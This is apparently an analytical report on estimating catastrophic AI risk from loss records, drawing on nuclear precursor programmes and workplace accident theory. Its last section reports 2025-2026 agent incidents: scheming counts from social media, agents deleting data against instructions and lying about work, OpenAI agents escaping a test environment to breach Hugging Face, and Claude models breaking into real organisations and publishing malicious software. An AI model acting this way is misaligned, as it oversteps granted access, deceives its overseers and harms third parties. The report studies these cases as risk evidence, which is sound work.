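Losses above $100 billion would occur about once in 30 years, once in 1,000 years or once in 300,000 years, depending on the column. These estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, even though all three columns start from the same count. A $100 billion loss is also far smaller than the catastrophe at issue. Extending the lines to $100 trillion, roughly a year of world economic output, gives estimates ranging from once in 4,000 years to once in 10 billion years.

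The exponent therefore has to be estimated very precisely. By a standard approximation, an exponent a estimated from n events has a standard error of a/√n. With 100 losses and a true exponent of 1, the standard error is 0.1 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2. Even if the record of those losses is perfect, this interval implies anywhere from 0.01 to 0.0001 events a year at $100 billion, a hundredfold range.

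A database that misses a larger share of small losses than of large ones can also make a disaster look more likely than it is. Suppose that the true exponent is 1 and that a database records 10% of losses around $1 million, with the share rising steadily to 100% at $1 billion. The missing small losses make the recorded line flatter, with an exponent of about 0.67. The database would hold 15 losses a year instead of 100, but an analyst who extended its line to $100 billion would get about 0.007 events a year, seven times the true figure.

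When the exponent is 1 or less and losses have no upper limit, the average loss under the formula is infinite. In practice, one huge event can cause more loss than all the others on record combined. Trout and colleagues warn that insurance breaks down under these conditions, because each new policy adds exposure to a catastrophe faster than it adds premiums to cover one.

### What nuclear accidents cost

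Sornette and colleagues used such a curve to test the nuclear industry's safety models. These models of individual plants typically give a chance of core damage between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year of operation, and a chance of a large early release of radioactivity about ten times lower.

The world's reactors had run for a combined 10,000 to 15,000 years. At the higher rates, the models imply about one core-damage accident and 0.1 large releases over that period. There had actually been three to five core-damage accidents, depending on how one counts the three damaged reactors at Fukushima, and two to four large releases. Sornette and colleagues call the gap worrisome but accept that such small numbers can't support broad conclusions.

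They therefore used a database of 99 nuclear events between 1952 and 2009 that had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. The losses followed a power law with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 and no visible upper limit, whereas the curve from the safety models dropped quickly beyond $1 billion. Losses above that level were about 100 times more frequent in the accident record than in the models.

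Part of that gap may come from the comparison itself. The model curve dates from the 1970s, and specialists already thought it might underestimate extreme events. The models cover single reactors, while the accident record includes other nuclear facilities. The factor of 100 applies only to the cost of accidents. For core damage, which American regulators estimate when they assess precursors, the record exceeded the models by a factor of about three to five.

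Sornette and colleagues suggest that the models underestimate how failures set off further failures. In their simple model of a cascade, an accident has a fixed probability β of moving on to another stage, and each stage multiplies the additional damage by a factor Λ. When Λ is greater than 1, large losses follow a power law with exponent

a = |ln β| / ln Λ

The curve from the safety models fits a β of 0.90 and a Λ of 1.05, which give an exponent of about 2.2. The accident record fits a β of 0.95 and a Λ of 1.10, which give an exponent of about 0.5, somewhat below the 0.7 from the direct fit. Changing each parameter by about 5% turns very large accidents from a remote possibility into the main source of loss, so an engineer could estimate each stage of an accident almost correctly and still be badly wrong about the worst outcomes.

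Nuclear accidents became less frequent after Chernobyl. Sornette and colleagues put the fall at roughly 70%, although the yearly rates on their chart, 3.6 before and slightly above 2 after, imply about 40%. But they found no significant change in the exponent of the severity distribution. They conclude that the industry had become better at preventing accidents from starting but no better at stopping them from getting worse. If AI followed the same pattern, the falling harm rates for driverless cars and chatbots would mean that large losses were becoming rarer only by the same proportion as small ones.

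### Objections to the fitted curves

An obvious objection to the nuclear curve is that it combines different kinds of facilities from more than half a century of changing technology. Sornette and colleagues answer that the exponent was similar in each period they examined. That helps, but their test could have missed a substantial change. The rates they report imply only about a dozen events before Three Mile Island. Even with 25 events in a period, the exponent's standard error would be about 0.14, so a true exponent of 0.9 could easily be estimated as 0.7.

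The database may also be incomplete. Its compiler, Benjamin Sovacool, searched archives, newspapers and press reports, where small events are easier to miss. When Sornette and colleagues raised the minimum size, the estimates clustered around 0.7 for losses above $30 million. This is a fairly good answer to the worry about missing small events, but it leaves fewer events to fit. Sornette and colleagues still consider the database too unreliable to base policy recommendations on.

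Other curves can look like a power law over the range of the data and then bend downwards. One is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. With suitable settings, it gives 100 losses a year above $1 million, about 10 above $10 million and 0.8 above $100 million. The power law with an exponent of 1 gives 100, 10 and 1, so telling the two apart would take decades of stable data. But above $100 billion, the lognormal gives only 0.00005 losses a year, a twentieth of the power law's figure. Every real curve must bend downwards somewhere because there is a limit to how much can be lost, but a bend beyond the largest recorded event can't be detected from the record.

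The nuclear study by Sornette and colleagues offers limited support for extrapolating AI losses. Major nuclear accidents had already happened, so they could compare the models with losses in the range that mattered. An AI analyst would have to extrapolate from ordinary losses to an event thousands of times larger than any in the data.

### Are AI losses growing?

A curve also has to describe the technology people will be using. Trout and colleagues argue that the largest losses from a single AI incident appear to be growing. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company sued Google, claiming that false statements in AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues expect some of the wrongful-death lawsuits over chatbots to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

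They offer the plausible explanation that people now trust AI with more consequential work while its reliability is improving more slowly than its capabilities. But a handful of examples can't establish a trend. Losses from AI in general don't show the same neat progression, because General Motors had already reported its $478 million loss over Cruise, which wasn't generative AI.

The largest loss on record also tends to grow simply because there are more incidents. Under a power law with exponent a, multiplying the number of events by k multiplies the typical size of the largest one by k^(1/a). Trout and colleagues' incident index rose 3.8-fold from 2023 to 2025. With an exponent of 1, the largest loss would be expected to grow 3.8-fold too, and with an exponent of 0.7 it would grow nearly sevenfold, even if the average incident were no worse. The same researchers report that American consumers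 filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140% from 2024, and this increase would raise the chance of a record settlement in the same way.

Money is also an imperfect measure of severity. Trout and colleagues describe a project in which American insurers and anaesthetists studied malpractice claims to make anaesthesia safer. Deaths and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 32% by the 1990s, but the average payment per paid claim rose. Larger AI settlements could likewise reflect changes in the law or in which cases people bring.

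Data from the MIT AI Incident Tracker don't settle whether incidents are becoming more severe. Its *High Severity Multiple Categories* reports that incidents with moderate or high ratings for several types of harm have increased every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. This count could rise because AI is used more or incidents are reported better. The tracker's *Harm Severity* comes closer to showing a trend in severity, with fewer Negligible ratings for toxic and malicious content in each of the past seven years. But the tracker also uses Negligible for incidents with no reported harm of the relevant type, so the change may only mean that a larger share of incidents now involves deepfakes or other harmful content.

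Individual losses are plausibly growing, but this is unproven. If they are, a curve fitted to past losses will underestimate future ones. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so actuaries would be fitting curves to losses from systems that companies had already replaced.

### A different process

Extending a curve also assumes that whatever causes small losses causes the largest ones too. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, allows for the possibility that it doesn't. His example is a warehouse where AI robots pick the goods. Most of the time their performance follows a distribution borrowed from older machines, but with a small probability ε it comes from a separate distribution with much more extreme failures:

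F(t) = (1 − ε) F_ordinary(t) + ε F_extreme(t)

F(t) is the probability that the outcome, such as a delay or a loss, is at most t. Because data on AI losses are so scarce, Perrier suggests that experts choose ε until better evidence is available.

The most important number is ε, but an analyst can learn very little about it from ordinary failures, even by measuring the curve of their losses perfectly. Suppose that 1,000 failures are on record and none is extreme. The chance of such a record is about 90% if ε is 1 in 10,000 and 99.9% if ε is 1 in a million. The record therefore barely favours the lower value, although the two values differ by a factor of 100.

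*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a more extreme version. Some property of an AI system, such as its computing power or autonomy, varies around a critical value. There is no loss while the property stays below that value, but when it rises above it, the system jumps to a new state and the loss can be enormous. If AI risk worked this way, a loss record would stay empty until the disaster, and the only useful data would be about how close the system was to the threshold.

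This model illustrates mathematically what a separate process could look like, but it uses no data and provides no evidence that AI works that way. Perrier also leaves open what the critical property would be. The argument has a gap too, because one step assumes that losses become unlimited right at the threshold, while in the main example they grow gradually from zero beyond it.

In the nuclear record, by contrast, Sornette and colleagues found a single line running from modest losses to the largest, which they take as a sign that accidents of very different sizes share structural causes. But a reactor accident gets worse in stages, and each stage leaves physical damage whose cost can be estimated. It is less clear that a loss of human control over AI would begin with small financial losses.

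Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. An ordinary fault that would cost one customer a few thousand dollars could therefore affect a large share of customers on the same day, and the total loss would depend on how many organisations shared the supplier. A curve fitted to past losses at single companies would not account for this.

Mariami Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors, who developed the loss-of-control levels, expect people to lose control of AI gradually. She describes a model that first withholds information, then misleads people, and later acts against their intentions, while seeming normal most of the time. If she is right, there should be plenty of early signs, but many would involve no measurable harm. The malicious code that the maintainer rejected caused no loss, so it would add nothing to a curve of losses.

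## Do minor and major accidents share causes? Evidence from industry

Safety engineers have argued since the 1930s about whether people can learn anything about large accidents from small ones. The argument began in workplaces, where managers who wanted to prevent deaths had few deaths to study but many minor injuries. Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe from today's failures poses the same problem in a more extreme form.

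### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich studied the cost of accidents at around 1,500 organisations. In 1931 he concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injured nobody. The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* describes those 300 as unintended events that damaged equipment or materials, some of which could have hurt someone. Safety trainers usually draw the three numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many now call the 300 accidents near misses.

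The triangle combines a claim about numbers with a claim about causes. The claim about numbers is that one accident in 330 causes a major injury in every workplace. If so, the escalation probability is always about 0.3%, and anyone can estimate the number of major accidents from a count of minor ones. The claim about causes, known as the common-cause hypothesis, is that similar accidents have the same causes whether they kill someone or only break a window. On this view, chance determines how bad the outcome is, so removing the causes of minor accidents also prevents major ones.

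Minor and major accidents can share causes without occurring in a fixed ratio, and vice versa. Workers may slip on the same greasy ladder rungs at two metres and at twenty, but a much larger share of the falls from twenty metres will be fatal, so the ratio of minor to fatal injuries changes with height even though the cause is the same. Conversely, a factory might have 300 cut fingers and one boiler fire every year. That ratio is steady, but better knife guards would not prevent boiler fires.

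Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his original data are not available and it is unclear how he distinguished minor from major injuries. There is also no obvious reason to expect electric shocks and sprained ankles to escalate equally often. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, James Howe, a former safety official at the United Auto Workers union, says Heinrich's triangle misled companies into thinking that if they worked on minor incidents, major ones would go away.

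The common-cause hypothesis is more plausible, but it becomes trivial if people define causes too broadly. Heinrich also attributed 88% of accidents to unsafe acts by workers. Fred Manuele, another critic whom Safety+Health quotes, thinks this figure did the most harm because it focused prevention on workers. "Unsafe acts" is also so broad that almost any two accidents share it as a cause. In AI, "badly specified goals" could similarly group a chatbot that flatters its users with an agent that disables its own monitoring.

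### Comparing fatal and non-fatal accidents

One way to test the hypothesis is to compare accidents that killed someone with accidents that didn't. *Fatal and non fatal occupational accidents identical versus differential causation* did this for 99 serious accidents at work, 20 of them fatal, by analysing the workplace and the accident at each site. The fatal accidents differed from the others in type and in contributing factors. This result favours Petersen's rival hypothesis that different circumstances produce minor and major injuries.

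This is weaker evidence against Heinrich than it looks. All 99 accidents were serious, so the comparison leaves out the minor accidents that make up most of the triangle. The sample also mixed different types of accident. If falls from a height often kill and accidents with hand tools almost never do, falls will make up a much larger share of the deaths than of the injuries. The two groups will then seem to have different causes, even if fatal and non-fatal falls have the same ones. Heinrich's claim was about similar accidents, so a fair test has to compare accidents from the same type of hazard.

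In a 2015 paper in *Safety Science*, Bellamy compared fatal with non-fatal workplace accidents, and everyday workplace accidents with major industrial ones. She concluded that studying small accidents can help people prevent big ones, provided that the analysis stays within one type of hazard.

Another test is whether minor accidents at a site predict fatal ones there. Patrick Yorio, a statistician at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, led a study of tens of thousands of mines from 2000 to 2012. He reports in ISHN's *The safety triangle a useful yet complicated theory* that less severe events at a mine helped predict a later death there. This supports using minor accidents as a warning sign, but it doesn't show that minor and fatal accidents have the same causes. A badly run mine may have more sprained ankles and more roof collapses, even though preventing the sprains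 wouldn't prevent the collapses.

### Texas City

An oil refinery has two different safety problems. Personal safety means preventing slips, falls, cuts and burns, while process safety means keeping flammable and toxic materials inside the tanks and pipes. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery is the standard example of how misleading it can be to judge one by the other. According to the usual account of the official inquiries, the refinery had good figures for personal injuries while BP neglected process safety.

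*Death of the Safety Triangle* (2015), a blog post by the certification company NQA, summarises one of those inquiries, the Baker report, as finding little relationship between everyday near misses and the circumstances that lead to a major process disaster. Taken literally, that goes too far. If an operator notices that a tank is overfilling and shuts the valve in time, that is also a near miss, and it could have led to an explosion. The finding makes more sense if the everyday near misses are mostly slips and dropped tools.

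The total number of incidents can fall while the risk of a major accident rises. In an invented example, a refinery records 320 slips and cuts and 10 leaks of flammable gas a year. A safety campaign halves the slips and cuts but takes staff away from maintenance, and the leaks double to 20. The total falls from 330 to 180, so anyone who applied Heinrich's ratio would conclude that the risk of a major accident had nearly halved. If explosions start with leaks, that risk has doubled. Howe says that some of the worst disasters of the preceding ten years happened at companies that already had award-winning injury rates.

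AI incident databases mix hazards in the same way, so a fall in deepfake scams could hide a rise in agents evading their operators' controls.

### How a reactor fault gets a probability

For each event, nuclear regulators work out what else would have had to go wrong for the reactor core to be damaged, rather than relying on a fixed ratio or a broad category of causes. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began doing this in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. A review committee had recommended in 1978 that the agency make more use of operating experience.

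The main tool is an event tree. It starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of grid power, and branches into success and failure at each safety system that should respond. Every path ends in either a safe reactor or a damaged core. Analysts place the real event on the tree and mark the equipment that failed. They allow for the chance that operators could have restored it, and give everything else its usual probability of failure. The probabilities of all the paths that end in damage add up to the conditional core damage probability, which is the programme's version of an escalation probability.

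That calculation works for an event that actually upset the plant. Often, though, staff find a fault that nothing has yet put to the test, such as a backup generator that would not have started. Analysts then estimate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted:

increase ≈ rate of upsets × duration of the fault × probability that the other safeguards fail

Suppose a plant loses grid power about three times a century, and one of its two backup generators was out of order for three months. The other generator fails one time in 50, and the crew fails to restore power in time one time in ten. With these invented numbers, the increase in risk is 0.03 × 0.25 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 15 in a million. That is above the programme's threshold of one in a million, so the fault counts as a precursor even though nothing happened during those three months.

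For events that upset the plant, the threshold is either one in a million or the plant's own probability of core damage after an irrecoverable loss of feedwater or condenser cooling, whichever is higher. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses this rule to screen out routine shutdowns. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana triggered an automatic shutdown. Analysts put the probability of core damage at 6 in a million, below the plant's threshold of 18 in a million, so the fire was not counted as a precursor. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) still includes the fire's probability, so readers can recount with a lower threshold.

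Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Initial screening removed 141, and the year's final count was ten precursors. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, calls compliance with the reporting law "virtually absolute", because the NRC stations inspectors permanently at every plant and the penalties are severe. But one of the ten precursors came from an inspection and had no event report. Plants usually don't have to file a report when a single part of a duplicated safety system fails.

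The programme found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period. Two of them, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the risk from all 74, so an analyst who gave each precursor equal weight would greatly understate the importance of those two.

### The first estimate and its critics

Minarick and Kukielka (1982) published the programme's first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. Their team screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, reviewed 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors. They classed 52 as significant, meaning the chance of severe core damage was at least one in a thousand.

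They then combined these chances into an industry-wide average of 0.0017 to 0.0045 severe core damage accidents per reactor-year, or one accident in every 220 to 590 years of running a reactor. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors would have an accident every two to six years.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, reviewed the study and concluded that the estimate was 30 times too high. *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983) lists the institute's reasons: some of the selected failures were not relevant, the event trees were too general to reflect the equipment at each plant, and the study gave operators too little credit for improvising.

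Those are objections to the study's method, but the industry body also changed what was being estimated. It added reactor-years up to 1982 to the exposure without adding any precursors from 1979 to 1982. Adding exposure without looking for new precursors will make any industry look safer. It also counted the expected benefits of repairs made after Three Mile Island, which are relevant to the risk after 1979 but can't show that the earlier risk was lower.

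The disagreement over judgement is clearest in the Browns Ferry fire of March 1975, which damaged electrical cables at a plant in Alabama. The core needed water. If the high-pressure pumps failed, operators would have to lower the reactor's pressure so that low-pressure pumps could take over. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) compares the probabilities that the two teams used.

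| Step | Probability of failure, Minarick and Kukielka | Probability of failure, industry review |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure pumps supply water | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Operators lower the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure pumps supply water | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The core is damaged if the high-pressure pumps fail and either of the later steps also fails. These three steps alone give

Minarick and Kukielka: 1.0 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1) ≈ 0.33

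Industry review: 0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0035

Both teams studied the same fire at the same plant with similar trees. Their published results for the complete trees were 0.39 and just under 0.004, which differ by a factor of about 100.

Part of the reason is that analysts had to judge whether operators could have repaired failed equipment in time. Minarick and Kukielka generally assumed operators had a 90% chance of success if they could easily fix a fault from the control room, and 50% if they had to go to the equipment. Basin and colleagues therefore treat the industry-wide figure as a rough indicator, not an accurate frequency. They think the ranking of events is more reliable, because errors that affect all events similarly do little to change their order. Basin and colleagues worked for the company that employed Minarick and Kukielka, so their review was not fully independent.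 But Minogue, who directed the NRC's research office, also put identifying the important accident sequences first and estimating the overall frequency last.

Also, about half of the estimate came from one accident, Three Mile Island, where the core really was damaged. In the preface to the 1982 study, William Cottrell asks whether anyone could have said in early 1979 that such an accident would happen once every four years or once every hundred. He reports a simple calculation suggesting that the estimate could be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high.

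### What happened after 1979

After the criticism, the contractors lowered their range slightly. Later estimates were much lower.

| Estimate | Accidents per reactor-year | One accident in |
|---|---|---|
| Precursors of 1969–79, original | 0.0017 to 0.0045 | 220 to 590 reactor-years |
| Precursors of 1969–79, revised | 0.0013 to 0.0035 | 290 to 770 reactor-years |
| Average of published plant models, early 1983 | 0.0003 | 3,300 reactor-years |
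| Precursors of 1980–81 | 0.00016 | 6,250 reactor-years |

Sattison attributes the drop after 1979 partly to more reliable systems and extra protection. He says the number of precursors per year was about the same in both periods, but by his totals, 169 in 11 years and 58 in two, it nearly doubled, from 15 to 29. More reactors may explain some of the increase. The count rose even though the estimated risk per reactor-year fell by more than 90%. Two years is too short a period to be sure how far the risk fell, because one event as serious as the Browns Ferry fire would have changed the result completely.

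No American commercial reactor has suffered severe core damage since Three Mile Island. If an average of 90 reactors were running between 1980 and 2024, they accumulated about 4,000 reactor-years. At the 1969–79 rate, we would expect between 7 and 18 accidents in that time. Even at the lower end, the chance of having none is about one in 900, so the rate clearly fell.

The first estimate could still have been right for its own period, because regulators and companies changed the plants after 1979, partly in response to the worst precursors. We also can't tell from the later record which of the lower estimates is best. The plant models imply about 1.2 accidents in 4,000 reactor-years and the 1980–81 precursors imply about 0.6, so having none would be unsurprising under either.

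The same difficulty would arise with AI. If developers fix the faults that incidents reveal, an estimate based on those incidents will soon be out of date, and the absence of a catastrophe won't show whether it was ever right. The most useful result of the reactor programme was probably the list of dangerous sequences of events, which engineers could act on without agreeing on the total probability of an accident.

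### Passing through the same barriers

A smaller incident is informative about a larger one when it gets past several of the same barriers before another one stops it, as two reactor incidents show. At Three Mile Island, the reactor lost its feedwater and a relief valve stuck open. In June 1985, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its main feedwater, an operator accidentally cut off the emergency supply, and a relief valve failed to close properly. But this time the operators closed a second valve behind it and restored the feedwater by hand. Analysts put the chance of core damage at one in a hundred.

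As in the nuclear war models, the yearly rate of a major accident is the rate at which something starts to go wrong, multiplied by the chance that each barrier in turn fails. A record of small events helps estimate only the terms involved in those events. A gas leak caught by an alarm is evidence of how often leaks start and how often alarms work, while a worker's fall on the stairs involves none of these terms. This would explain why Bellamy found that small accidents are useful within one type of hazard, and why a single ratio for all accidents is implausible.

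Analysts usually have little or no data on the later terms, so they need a model of the system to estimate them. Minogue warns that the further along an event tree one goes, the more a frequency depends on extrapolation instead of observation. Even an early step can be poorly known. The 1982 study estimated the reliability of emergency feedwater in one major type of reactor from only eight failures.

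By this test, a driverless car that hits a cyclist provides no evidence about loss of human control, while an agent that evades its developer's monitoring provides some. Turning that evidence into a probability requires a list of the remaining barriers and a rough estimate of how often each one fails. Reactor analysts had some of this information in 1979, because the government had published a detailed study of accident sequences in 1975. According to Sattison, a precursor programme needs mature risk models, consistent reporting rules and a recognised authority to run it.

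### Accidents without a broken part

Some researchers doubt that any list of barriers can capture how disasters happen. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators can't understand in time. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that an accident can happen even when every component works as its designers specified, because the danger lies in how the components interact. If so, a record of component failures could give no warning of a disaster.

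The reactor programme provides some support for this view. Minogue thought that significant differences between predictions were caused by linked failures and "subtle interactions", which risk models could not then represent. He also noted that the models handled Three Mile Island's general sequence well but not the operators' mistaken actions. In 1990 the programme identified 28 precursors and set aside 53 other potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or there was too little information about them.

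Linked failures can also make the arithmetic badly wrong. Suppose a system calls on three barriers 1,000 times a year and each fails 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together about once a year. If a fault in a shared power supply causes 10 of each barrier's failures, all three fail together about 11 times a year. Each barrier fails 100 times in both cases, so someone who had only those counts couldn't tell the two cases apart.

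But a good precursor programme also looks at failures in combination. From the start, the screening rules for the commission's programme selected any report of two or more failures, and analysts now also search other reports from the same plant for faults that overlapped in time. For Davis-Besse in 2002, they combined cracked nozzles and damage to the reactor vessel's lid with a drain that might have clogged and pumps that might have failed, though staff had discovered these problems on different dates. Together, the problems raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000. As of July 2024, this was the most recent event on the commission's list of significant precursors.

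Events that don't fit the model can also help analysts improve it. Sattison argues that if analysts can't place a noteworthy event on any known sequence, the model may be inadequate. The loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California in 1978, for example, arguably revealed a new class of accident, in which the reactor cools too fast, and led to research on it. Minogue found that the eight most serious precursors of 1980–81 all belonged to known classes of accident, although some involved unusual combinations of failures. By 1997 the programme reported no potentially significant events that were impractical to analyse.

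This answers Perrow's objection better than Leveson's. An unforeseen combination of faults will often happen in part before it happens in full, and a plant that has to report faults will then have some record of it. But if every component is working as specified, there may be no fault to report. A reporting rule based on malfunctions could therefore miss an AI agent that pursues a badly chosen instruction exactly as written. Even when someone reports a strange event, analysts can recognise it as new only if they already have a model of the known ways to fail.

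## AI agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 as possible precursors

AI agents carry out tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. In 2025 and 2026, people caught agents deleting files against instructions, lying about their work and breaking into strangers' systems. Among recorded AI failures, these look most like the first steps towards a loss of human control, so they are the obvious ones to count as precursors.

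### A count from social media

In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted such events from posts on X. They define scheming as an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its users or developers didn't intend. They also include incidents that meet only one part of this definition, such as an agent openly ignoring an order.

The study collected about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each one mentioned AI, contained a word that suggested scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, then removed about 95% of them. The study's abstract calls the remaining 183,420 posts "transcripts". Very few of them contained clear evidence of scheming.

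A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each remaining post from 0 to 9. A post needed at least a 5 to qualify, which required a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that scheming explains better than an ordinary mistake does. The evidence could be partial or of doubtful credibility. In total, 895 posts qualified, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. The incident that scored 8 involved the coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer after he rejected its code.

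Shaffer Shane and colleagues investigated the background of some incidents, but for most they relied on the post itself. A user can fake a screenshot or leave out the instructions that provoked the agent. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. The model agreed with their consensus slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70 on a version of the kappa statistic). But the researchers had picked many of those posts for showing the behaviours of interest, so the check can't measure how often the model scores an ordinary post too high.

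If the model wrongly passed even one post in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 incidents would be false, yet a sample of 52 would probably contain no such error. But false positives can't easily explain a rise over time. At a constant error rate of one in 1,000, about 31 of the first month's 65 incidents and 53 of the last month's 319 would be false. Removing them would increase the rise from fivefold to nearly eightfold.

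The study also failed to merge some posts about the same incident. Its appendix describes five posts about Replit, a company that offers a coding agent, and the study counts them as five incidents. Two are about the deletion of one database, two are about the wiping of one codebase, and one is a round-up of failures by several products. A few such errors make little difference to a total of 698.

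Most of the incidents did limited damage that people could repair. Among the exceptions, one agent deleted a system that held two and a half years of student submissions, and another transferred about $270,000 in cryptocurrency to a stranger. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic scheming, and they acknowledge that the agents in the most harmful cases may have misunderstood their instructions.

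### A fivefold rise without a denominator

The number of incidents grew 4.9-fold between the first month and the last, while posts that passed the first filter grew 1.7-fold and posts with any negative reaction to AI grew 1.3-fold. Comparing these growth rates is a reasonable way to check whether people had just started talking more about misbehaving AI. The comparison may overcorrect, because shocking incidents also prompt discussion. One incident, in which an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails, accounts for 112 of the 895 qualifying posts.

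The comparison doesn't correct for how much people used agents. The number of posts on the subject is at best a proxy for the probability that an incident is reported. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 gives about 2.9, which is the combined growth in exposure and harm rate. If people gave agents three times as much work in March as in October, the average task was no more dangerous in March. That much growth is plausible, because companies released several agent-oriented models in those months and a free framework called OpenClaw appeared in November.

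Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use among the possible explanations. They also say that measuring a model's tendency to scheme would require knowing in how many interactions it could have schemed but didn't, which public posts can't show.

The think tank now runs a continuing count of incidents, the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, the Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, about 94% more than in June. The OECD's monitor lists the announcement as a single event, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), so one entry there covers more than 300 incidents.

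July was probably not a record. The original study found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, and the June figure works out at 158. If the Observatory kept the same method, the monthly count halved between March and June and then recovered, which looks more like fluctuation than a steady rise.

Reports also differ on what the Observatory's running total covers. Eastern Eye reports more than 1,600 incidents for 2026, whereas 0dev reports that the Observatory had tracked 1,664 in total by August. The published monthly figures fit either reading, so the claim that all the incidents happened in 2026 is unconfirmed.

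Both totals are large compared with those in news-based records. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, which covers every kind of AI, added 148 entries from May to July 2026. The Observatory counted about 460 incidents in June and July alone.

### Agents that reached real systems

The best-documented incidents happened while companies were testing or training their models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face. More than 1,200 agents were communicating with one another, and about 700 took part in the attack.

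Fortune (2026) attributes the escape to a previously unknown software vulnerability. METR, an independent AI evaluator, concluded in August that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI says that the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and that it realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so it can't have knowingly stopped the attack. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the breach. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, relaying The Guardian, reports that OpenAI staff had noticed signs of uncontrolled behaviour some weeks before the escape.

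The breach led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among transcripts that its first search had missed.

| Model | Outcome | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a real company and extracted several hundred rows of data | Not the model, which continued after recognising that the company was real |
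| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and broke into a security company | The public software registry removed the package after about an hour |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic had tried only a preliminary assessment by September |

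In all four cases, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the test was misconfigured and the connection was open. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models arguably had good reason to think that everything was simulated. It changed its view in September and now also names two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

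Britain's AISI had a similar incident in the cyber test described earlier, when a Claude agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The attempt failed because the maintainer refused, and it became public because AISI reported it. Anthropic planned to assess that case separately.

Anthropic then widened its search to milder cases and published the results on 9 October 2026. On 8 October, it told the State Department that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The applications were incomplete, and the department didn't process any of them. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the August batch to 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates it to 2026.

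According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic explained one such case by saying that an unreleased model submitted a real government form because the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Anthropic didn't name the agency, so this may not explain the visa forms.

The same review found a false tip about a murder that another Claude model had sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The model had been doing example tasks on random web pages, and Anthropic thinks it was producing sample content and did not intend to mislead. A spam filter caught the tip. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police nine days later.

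OpenAI's agents also reached government sites while looking for statistics. Euro.cz's *Austrálie řeší útok, který nemá obdoby* reports that one of them opened non-public files on a portal of Australia's Medicare system, although the prime minister said there was no sign that it had reached personal data. OpenAI discovered this in August during an internal review and notified Australia on 10 September.

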